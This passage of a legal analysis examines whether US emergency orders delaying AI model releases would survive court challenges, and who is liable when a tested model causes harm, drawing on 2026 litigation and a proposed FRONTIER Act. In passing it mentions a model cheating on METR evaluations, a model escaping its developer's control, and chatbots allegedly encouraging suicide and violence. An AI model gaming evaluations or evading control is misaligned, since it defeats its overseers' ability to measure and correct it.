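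## Would a delay order survive a challenge in US courts?

An order to stop selling access to a dangerous model would probably survive a court challenge if Congress had clearly authorized it and officials had written down their evidence. An order against publishing a model's weights would be more likely to fail, because courts may treat the weights as speech. An order with no clear statute behind it would be the easiest to defeat.

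No court is known to have ruled on an order to delay or withdraw an AI model. The best guides are older cases about newspapers, films, encryption software and food supplements, together with two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, brought the June lawsuit against the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion's staff include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on their legality had appeared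 by early December.

The government could now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that officials might do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a case about the no-fly list, the Supreme Court held that the government must show that it won't repeat the conduct being challenged.

Anthropic's own lawsuits concern a different dispute, over how the Department of War could use Claude. The company's contracts barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. When Anthropic refused in February, he labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

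In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, denied it a hearing and acted without a reasonable basis. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The vote was 2 to 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's interpretation of the narrower statute, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it found that the department had acted over a contract term, not the company's views on regulation.

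On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

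These cases are an imperfect guide because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what a company may sell to others. But the D.C. Circuit's decision would matter a great deal under the FRONTIER Act, because the federal courts in Washington, D.C. would hear every challenge to an emergency order.

### Are weights, code or answers speech?

In the 1990s the government treated publishing encryption software online as an export and required a license for it. Daniel Bernstein sued over an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. In *Junger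 v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts must consider what the code does as well as what it communicates.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People can read source code, but nobody can learn an idea by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, which resemble object code in this respect.

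The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption rules, argues that limits on AI models raise the same free speech concerns. A developer could add that a digital film, like a model's weights, is a long list of numbers that nobody can read without a machine, yet the First Amendment plainly protects it. The government would answer that a film carries its maker's message, while a model produces whatever its user requests. The question is close, so legislators would be wise to write any rule on weights as if the First Amendment applied.

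Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

An order against selling access is easier to defend than one against publishing weights. It leaves the developer free to publish its research, and it can be limited to certain requests or users. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore for prostitution on the premises because the state was not targeting the books. The government could similarly argue that it was closing a hacking service, not targeting the content of the model's output.

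That argument is weaker for the pathogen model, which is dangerous because of the information it provides. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a more demanding test to a law that restricted expert advice to terrorist groups, although it upheld the law. The government may therefore have an easier time in court stopping a model that carries out cyberattacks than one that provides instructions for making a virus, even though the virus could kill far more people.

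If a court found the order content-neutral, it would ask whether the order served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law under that test in 2025. If the order targeted content, the government would normally have to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive effective means. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest. The developer of a hosted model could propose a filter as a less restrictive option, but users can remove a filter from downloaded weights.

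### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government after courts had barred the *Times* from publishing them for 15 days. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

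Few safety tests could meet that standard. In the earlier worked examples, a single flag had a 30 percent chance of being right, and a dangerous model had an assumed 10 percent chance of causing serious harm, so a flagged release would have a 3 percent chance of causing serious harm. A second independent flag would raise this only to about 8 percent. Damage from published weights would be irreparable, but officials could rarely show that it would be certain or immediate.

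The government's best precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because wrongly allowing it might help cause nuclear war. He did not require proof that war would follow. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. In the Pentagon Papers case, several justices had stressed that Congress had given the government no such power to block publication. The FRONTIER Act would provide a statute for AI comparable to the Atomic Energy Act.

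*The Progressive* is weak support, however, because no appeals court ruled on the injunction and the government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper published similar information. A developer could cite that outcome to argue that a delay is pointless if a Chinese company is about to release an equally capable open-weight model.

Licensing schemes face a further test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and set out three safeguards:

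- the censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect the film;
- any restraint before a ruling must be brief and last for a fixed time;
- the court must decide promptly.

Six years later, in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs*, the Court upheld a customs law by reading deadlines into it. Officials had 14 days to file a case over seized pictures, and the courts had 60 more days to finish it.

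The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is shorter than those 74 days combined, but the department would not have to go to court. The developer would have to sue, and could do so only after a final order. The judge would have to move quickly but would have no deadline for a decision. If *Freedman* applied to weights, these procedures would probably fail.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about approval rules. They expect courts to treat such a rule as an "administrative" prior restraint, which is easier to defend than a ban on publishing research, and to allow it if the procedure is fair. The government could also cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. But Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the department to file a case within two weeks whenever it wants to stop a release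 of weights.

Officials cannot avoid these rules by asking informally. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, and the police followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship, although the commission had no power to ban books. OpenAI chose to cooperate with the GPT-5.6 request. It could have raised a similar claim, but it would have had to show coercion.

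### Can officials act first and hold a hearing later?

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) requires judges to weigh three factors: the company's interest; the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedures; and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

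All three are large in the pathogen case. A 45-day delay could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A single flag would more often be wrong than right, so a chance to challenge it would be valuable. The government would be trying to prevent a possible pandemic.

The government would rely on *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Officials had seized a food supplement in 11 separate actions because they thought its labels were misleading. The Supreme Court said the company didn't need a hearing beforehand because it could defend itself in the court cases that followed each seizure. The justices also refused to let a judge review the officials' initial finding separately. If officials could act first over misleading labels, they have a stronger reason to do so over a pathogen.

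*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) also helps the government. The Supreme Court allowed bank regulators to suspend an executive and then take up to 90 days to hear him and decide, twice the length of a provisional order. But a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified, whereas nobody outside the Commerce Department would have to approve an order against a model.

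A developer's best reply is that the law upheld in *Ewing* guaranteed an eventual court hearing, while the FRONTIER Act does not if a provisional order lapses. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court upheld the immediate suspension of a horse trainer but faulted New York for letting him serve the entire 15 days before he could get a decision. The House bill avoids part of this problem, because a developer that applied on day 2 would have the department's decision by day 32. However, the department would be reviewing its own order, which isn't unconstitutional by itself but makes the lack of court review harder to defend.

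The exception for constitutional claims is also narrower than it appears. The U.S. House of Representatives text preserves a claim that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly cover a company's claim that the Secretary used a valid statute to punish a critic, as Judge Lin found Hegseth had done under another law. Courts avoid reading statutes to bar constitutional claims, so a judge would probably hear the claim anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the exception.

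The criminal penalty creates a more serious problem. An executive who willfully defied a provisional order could face ten years in prison. If the order had lapsed and no final order had replaced it, the bill, read literally, would bar the trial court from asking whether the order was justified. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court required some meaningful review of an official decision before prosecutors could use it to establish a crime. The penalty for defying an unreviewed order is therefore one of the weakest parts of the bill.

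The bill's exception to advance notice would also be hard to justify for the pathogen model. Three weeks before launch, the Secretary would have time to give the developer several days to reply, and a court might reasonably ask why the Secretary had skipped this step when nobody could use the model yet. The exception would be easier to justify for a model already on sale, such as Fable 5, or one that was escaping its developer's control.

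A case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows why letting a company reply before the government acts can matter. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained that the company cannot reach or change a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Judge Lin concluded that officials could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding by asking first. She cited *Hesai*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit required notice before the government labeled a firm a Chinese military company, unless officials showed a particular need for urgency.

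The D.C. Circuit panel was more forgiving in Anthropic's own case, accepting that urgency justified giving notice afterward. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel also considered any error harmless, because the company had later received the evidence, answered it and lost. In April the same court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In the part of its reasoning reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court treated a prior hearing as valuable to Anthropic mainly for protecting profitable contracts. Judges who see a delayed launch as mainly a financial loss would be unlikely to lift an emergency order quickly.

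Foreign developers would have a weaker case. A company with no presence in the United States generally has no due process rights, though its American customers might sue over their own access.

### Does the agency have the power?

An agency can do only what Congress has authorized. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a new power of great economic and political importance to point to "clear congressional authorization". The Court rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because it lacked that authorization. A general licensing system for frontier AI, based on an old statute about something else, is close to what the doctrine forbids.

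Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. That is probably right for a permanent, industry-wide system. But the June controls lasted only 18 days, and a short order can end before a judge rules on it.

The government would answer that a temporary restriction on two models is a modest, specific use of national security powers, which Congress deliberately writes broadly. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in February 2026, when it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so its force in national security cases remains uncertain.

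*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also favors challengers because judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute. A court would therefore decide for itself whether using a model counts as an export, a theory that the Harvard Law Review essay calls doubtful. But Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control act from ordinary judicial review, so Legion cannot win just by showing that Commerce acted unreasonably. It has to argue that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers or violated the Constitution.

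The FRONTIER Act would solve most of this because it specifies the power, the official and the danger. A developer could still argue that Congress had delegated too much of its authority, but that argument rarely succeeds. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress need only state a general policy and set boundaries, and upheld a phone subsidy program under which regulators must raise "sufficient" funds. The House bill's casualty and damage thresholds are much more specific than that. Even Amodei's broader standard, "unacceptable risk to the public", would probably survive, although the three justices who dissented in the subsidy case favor stricter limits.

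In the same decision, the Court allowed the subsidy program to rely on a private company to calculate contributions because regulators kept the final say. The FRONTIER Act follows that pattern, since its private assessors (IVOs) can refer a model to the Secretary but cannot stop its release. A law that let a private assessor veto a release would be much harder to defend.

### How judges would treat a disputed or secret test

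Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying this standard ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. They don't rerun the test or choose between experts. The Supreme Court described the standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. In a nuclear waste case that year, the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

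Officials could therefore win with an uncertain test if they were open about the uncertainty. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. An order that quoted only the highest figure would be vulnerable, but it would have a fair chance if it gave all three and explained why the highest deserved attention.

A developer would do better to look for evidence the agency ignored. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic later showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. If it had given Commerce that evidence before a final order under the House bill, the Secretary would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous. Failing to do so would have been a stronger ground for reversal than the limits of the original test.

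An agency also generally has to defend its actions using the reasons it gave when it acted. The government's entire rationale for the California designation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Lutnick's June letter had a similar weakness because it gave no reasons. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because it would be based on written findings.

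Courts can still give the government considerable discretion. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" with Claude without examining every possible use of it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In her dissent, Judge Henderson thought the statute required deliberate subversion. If the full court adopts her view, it will show that officials must stay within the limits of the statute they invoke, even when they claim national security.

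Secret tests present another difficulty. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government must show a company facing a forced sale the unclassified evidence against it and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. The government may withhold classified evidence, which judges can read privately. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order at a hearing, with no stated exception for secrets.

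If the Secretary relied on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark, the department might have to show it to the developer or leave it out of the case. The problem could be smaller if the developer had employees with security clearances. Anthropic, for example, has held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting. A start-up without cleared staff would be at a disadvantage, so Congress should at least require an unclassified summary detailed enough for the developer to answer.

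### The six designs ranked by legal risk

This ranking is a judgment based on the cases above, and it assumes that Congress has passed a clear statute. It runs from 1 (least likely to lose in court) to 6 (most likely to lose).

| Design | Risk when it covers paid access | Risk when it covers publishing weights | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-and-report duty | 1 | 1 | It compels the developer to speak |
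| Waiting period | 2 | 4 | It holds back models that nobody has found dangerous |
| Court-ordered block | 3 | 3 | The government must prove its case each time |
| Duty not to release | 4 | 2 | "Unreasonable risk" may be too vague |
| Approval rule | 5 | 6 | Silence from the regulator can stop a release indefinitely |
| Suspension power | 6 | 5 | The order takes effect before a judge sees it |

A duty to test and report is the most likely to survive a challenge because it doesn't stop any release, but a court could still block it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. A requirement to report factual test results is easier to defend than one to report opinions on controversial subjects.

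A short waiting period for paid access is ordinary business regulation, much like the wait before a merger. A waiting period for publishing model weights would restrain every covered publisher, including those whose models had passed every test. Under a duty not to release a model, the government punishes the developer after release, so the duty avoids the presumption against prior restraint unless the government seeks an injunction. The duty's vagueness is a problem for both paid access and weights, but limiting penalties to developers that knowingly ignored a serious test result would reduce it.

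Having a judge decide whether to block a release makes the process fair to the developer, but it doesn't remove the free speech problem, since the Pentagon Papers case was also about injunctions. The government would still need very strong evidence to block the release of model weights.

Approval rules have a long history in drugs and aviation, and Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of applying them to paid access negligible. A power to suspend paid access is riskier because each order singles out one company, often on hurried evidence. For the release of model weights, an approval rule is riskier because it forbids publication until an official agrees, while a suspension at least begins with a finding of danger and has an end date.

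## Who is liable when a tested model causes harm?

The developer would be the main defendant in almost any US lawsuit over a harmful model. A government test that found risks would help victims prove that the developer knew of the danger, while a test that found none would help the developer show that it took care. Neither result would settle the case, because none of the state frontier AI laws makes passing a government test a defense. Victims could rarely sue the private assessors under the FRONTIER Act, and existing law makes it hard to sue the government.

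### Penalties and damages

The state can collect a penalty from a company to punish it for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt. Damages compensate the people a company injured, and the company can owe damages without having broken any AI statute.

Damages can be much larger than regulatory penalties. Suppose the developer releases the pathogen model from the earlier example, and six months later a user with no laboratory training starts an outbreak that kills 120 people. If juries valued each death at $10 million, the damages would come to $1.2 billion. The highest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

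*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints against OpenAI from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, all from one week in October. The states filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. Many of their accusations resemble claims the states had recently settled with Meta.

Courts award damages only after harm has occurred, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A plaintiff in federal court must normally show an injury that has already occurred or is "certainly impending", as the Supreme Court put it in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). A pre-release test could rarely show such an injury.

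### What victims have to prove

In a negligence case, the victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. Under a well-known test of reasonable care from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Juries seldom make this calculation, but it closely resembles the earlier break-even calculation for a delay.

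Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. Victims can claim that the design was defective or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. In many states they must show that a safer design was practical. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that also blocked some harmless requests. With a filter like that, a jury would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the lost usefulness.

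Bystanders can bring either kind of claim, which matters in an outbreak because most victims would never have used the model. But in many states, a business that lost only money, with no injury or property damage, cannot recover it through a negligence claim, so the victims of a large cyberattack would bear much of its cost.

Causation would probably be the hardest part of the pathogen case. The developer would argue that the attacker could have succeeded with a textbook or a rival's model. A study of novices could help test that argument. Suppose 10 novices in 100 succeed with public sources alone, and 25 in 100 succeed with the model. The model then accounts for 15 of the 25 successes, or 60 percent, so any given success more likely than not depended on it. If the model raised the number only from 10 to 18, it would account for 44 percent, and the statistics alone would not prove causation.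 Some courts reason this way about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk.

The attacker's conversations with the model would be better evidence than any statistic. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have them, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, there may be no surviving record.

A 45-day delay would have ended more than four months before this outbreak. Victims who blame the developer for not delaying the release would therefore also have to show that it would have used the time to repair the filter, and that the repaired filter would have stopped the attacker.

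### The cases so far

Most of the leading cases concern suicide or violence involving a single user. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* makes claims against OpenAI in negligence and in strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Both cover defective design and failure to warn. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI's defenses include misuse of the product and limited liability. A liability limit in a user agreement would be of little use against the outbreak's victims, who never accepted it.

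McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reviews similar theories in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 23-year-old. The plaintiffs attribute his mental illness to ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o. Lawyers in these cases also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week. If they prove this, the case will show how a jury treats a company that rushed its model's safety testing.

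Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech and allowed product liability claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

The closest cases to the pathogen example involve a user who attacks someone else. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting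 Suit* reports that the widow of one victim replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a plan to murder him.

OpenAI has a serious argument against liability in these cases, because a deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation between a careless company and the victim. The main exception is a crime of the kind the company should have guarded against. If a government test had found that the model could help novices with pathogens, a novice's attack using a pathogen would fit that exception well, because the test would have identified the kind of attack, though not the attacker.

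A verdict against social media companies has encouraged the plaintiffs. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a woman $3 million. CPTV calls the case the first jury trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other suits were pending. In *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, Dupré (2026) considers what the verdict could mean for AI companies. The verdict suggests that jurors will hold a company responsible for how it designed its software. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat harm to people who never used the product, since the plaintiff had used the apps herself.

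### One outbreak, three histories

What victims could prove about the outbreak would depend heavily on what happened before launch. The table compares three possible scenarios under current US law, using California's rules where states differ.

| | Released after an adverse government test | Released after a clean government test | Never tested for this danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Yes; officials had described it | Harder to show | Probably, from public warnings and tests of similar models |
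| Did the developer breach a statutory duty? | Only if it broke its own safety framework or another rule | Unlikely, unless it misled the public | Yes, if its framework promised the test |
| Punitive damages | A serious risk | Unlikely without concealment | Possible if it avoided testing deliberately |
| Evidence for victims | The test report and the company's reaction to it | The limits of the test | Few records; experts must test the model afterward |

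No US law in force forbids releasing a model because it did badly on a government test. People harmed by a model would therefore most likely argue that the developer broke its own safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow. California law presumes negligence when a company violates a statute meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury that occurred. The developer would reply that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, but the victims would be using the statute to show what reasonable care required, not to collect its penalty.

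The adverse test matters most for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. To win them in California, victims need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The best-known precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but Ford sold the car anyway. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

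A developer could defend releasing a model after a bad test result. If it had added a filter, commissioned a retest and written down why it disagreed with the officials, a jury might think it mistaken but not malicious. A company that launched on schedule without responding to the officials' report would have little to offer in its defense.

A clean test helps the developer show that it took care, but courts usually treat compliance with a government standard as evidence of care, not as a complete defense. The victims would examine how the officials tested the model. The officials may have had only two weeks, tested an earlier version, or been asked to check for hacking risks but not biological ones.

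The earlier worked examples show how much a test can change the negligence calculation. The table considers a foreseeable pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. It uses the assumptions of the break-even calculation, in which a 45-day delay costs the developer $616 million in sales. The model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous if a test flagged it, 5 percent if nobody tested it and about 1.2 percent if a test found nothing.

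| What the developer knew | Expected harm that a delay would avert | Negligent to release on schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| The test flagged the model | About $15 billion | Yes |
| Nobody had tested it | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| The test found nothing | About $580 million | No, by a narrow margin |

These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, but they show why a developer facing a danger this large is in a poor legal position if it hasn't tested its model. A test would have cost a tiny fraction of $616 million, and a jury would want to know why the developer had not run one.

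Victims would have less evidence against a company that never tested its model, because there would be no damaging report to find. Their experts would have to test the model after the outbreak, when the developer might have changed or retired it. If punitive damages depend mainly on bad test results, a cynical manager might prefer not to test. Courts can counter this by treating deliberate ignorance as conscious disregard, but victims would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

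The FRONTIER Act would leave more of a record. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, licensed assessors (IVOs) and the developers they assess would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Developers would also have to publish redacted versions. The bill exempts material that reaches the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests but has no such exemption for subpoenas, so victims could still ask a court for it. If they sued more than five years after the assessment, the developer might have lawfully destroyed it.

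### When approval protects a company

Two Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, show how much the wording of a statute matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the device after its most demanding review. The Medical Device Amendments bar states from imposing any requirement on a device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that a damages award under state law counts as such a requirement, so the patient's family lost.

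In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The Supreme Court let her keep an award of more than $6 million even though the FDA had approved the drug's label, because Congress had not expressly barred state injury suits over prescription drugs and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission.

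An AI approval rule could follow either model. If Congress copied the device clause, and a regulator had examined and approved the pathogen filter, the outbreak's victims could not argue that the filter should have been stronger. They could still sue if the developer had departed from the approved design. If the developer had lied to the regulator, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) would be another obstacle, because the Court left it to the FDA to punish fraud against the agency.

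Without such a clause, an AI developer would be in a position more like Wyeth's. The developer can tighten a filter within hours, so it could seldom claim that the approval had prevented it from making the model safer. If the law required permission for every update, the developer would have a stronger defense, but repairs would take longer.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no approval to rely on and no shield from liability. Its preemption clause could still block some state-law claims, because it covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new obligations on transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Citing *Riegel*, a developer would argue that "requirement" includes a damages award. The argument would work best against a claim that the company should have warned the public about its test results, because that duty resembles a transparency rule.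 It would be much weaker against a claim that the filter was badly designed, because design is not one of the three areas.

Victims have a good answer to both versions, because the clause exempts "generally applicable" laws, and negligence and product liability have applied to every industry for generations. A developer might also argue that the Secretary of Commerce had considered the model and declined to suspend it. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not prevent a suit over a boat engine that lacked one. Most injury claims would therefore probably survive, though Congress could prevent years of argument by adding a sentence to settle the question.

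### The dispute over safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In 2026, Illinois considered an unusually generous one in Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February and Cutinello describes as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

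To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before the release, and publish a transparency report at launch. Alternatively, a developer with a similar protocol could agree to follow the EU's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill didn't require the model to pass the evaluation, so a developer could have signed an agreement with CAISI, received the pathogen finding, released the model and kept its protection, unless a court found the developer reckless.

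The threshold also had the strange effect of making a case harder to win when the disaster was bigger. If a developer's carelessness killed 99 people, the victims' families could have sued for ordinary negligence, but if it killed 120, as in the outbreak, they would have had to prove recklessness.

OpenAI said it supported the bill because the bill focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Its representative also warned against a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description slightly overstates the bill's effect, since the bill kept liability for recklessness and for smaller harms.

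The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that SB 315 also has a "safe-harbor provision", but this provision lets a company comply through a substantially equivalent regime and does not protect the company from claims by injured people.

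On June 2, eleven days after SB 3444 stalled, OpenAI published its federal blueprint, which says liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" leaves room for a conditional safe harbor like the one in SB 3444, so this may not be the reversal it appears to be. Khan criticizes the principle for leaving out the standard of care, who may sue, and whether following the framework protects a company from liability or merely counts as evidence of care. The blueprint also focuses on the severity of the harm instead of the company's conduct, which is the basis of most liability law. This could leave people with significant but smaller injuries without a remedy.

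The argument for a safe harbor is that, without one, companies have an incentive to avoid finding risks. Every test creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer may read to a jury, so a company that expects protection may test more thoroughly and share more with the government. A clear rule also helps smaller developers, who cannot insure against a loss of unknown size.

Opponents answer that if paperwork protects a company from liability, the company will concentrate on the paperwork. Once it has met the conditions for protection, they argue, it has less reason to spend money on dangers that regulators did not foresee, and regulators will foresee few of the dangers from AI. Rogers's study of medical devices gives this some support, since it linked a fall in serious adverse events partly to manufacturers losing a legal defense. In 1995 Michigan passed a law protecting the makers of FDA-approved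 drugs from most injury suits, and it repealed the law in 2023.

Opponents of SB 3444 have the stronger argument, because the bill's protection did not depend on how the developer responded to a bad test result. A narrower rule could keep most of the incentive to test. Texas, for example, presumes that an FDA-approved drug warning was adequate but lets victims rebut the presumption in certain circumstances. An AI law could give a similar presumption to a developer that reported a dangerous finding promptly, repaired the model and passed a retest.

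Khan points out that even a fully liable company cannot undo a biological attack by paying damages, and that a company with $100 billion in assets could pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion pandemic.

### Suing the assessor

Unlike developers, licensed IVOs are immune under section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act from federal and state claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A hospital that lost its computer systems in an attack could recover nothing from the assessor, even if the assessor had lied.

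Families of the outbreak's victims could use the exception for willful misconduct, but they would need clear and convincing evidence of it. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, which protects the makers of vaccines and other treatments from liability in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the assessor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification, and despite an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh any benefit. An assessor that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's recommendations could not meet the definition.

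The families would also have to describe the misconduct before seeing the assessor's documents, because the bill bars discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. The PREP Act balances its immunity with a federal compensation program for people who suffer serious injuries, but the FRONTIER Act has no such program.

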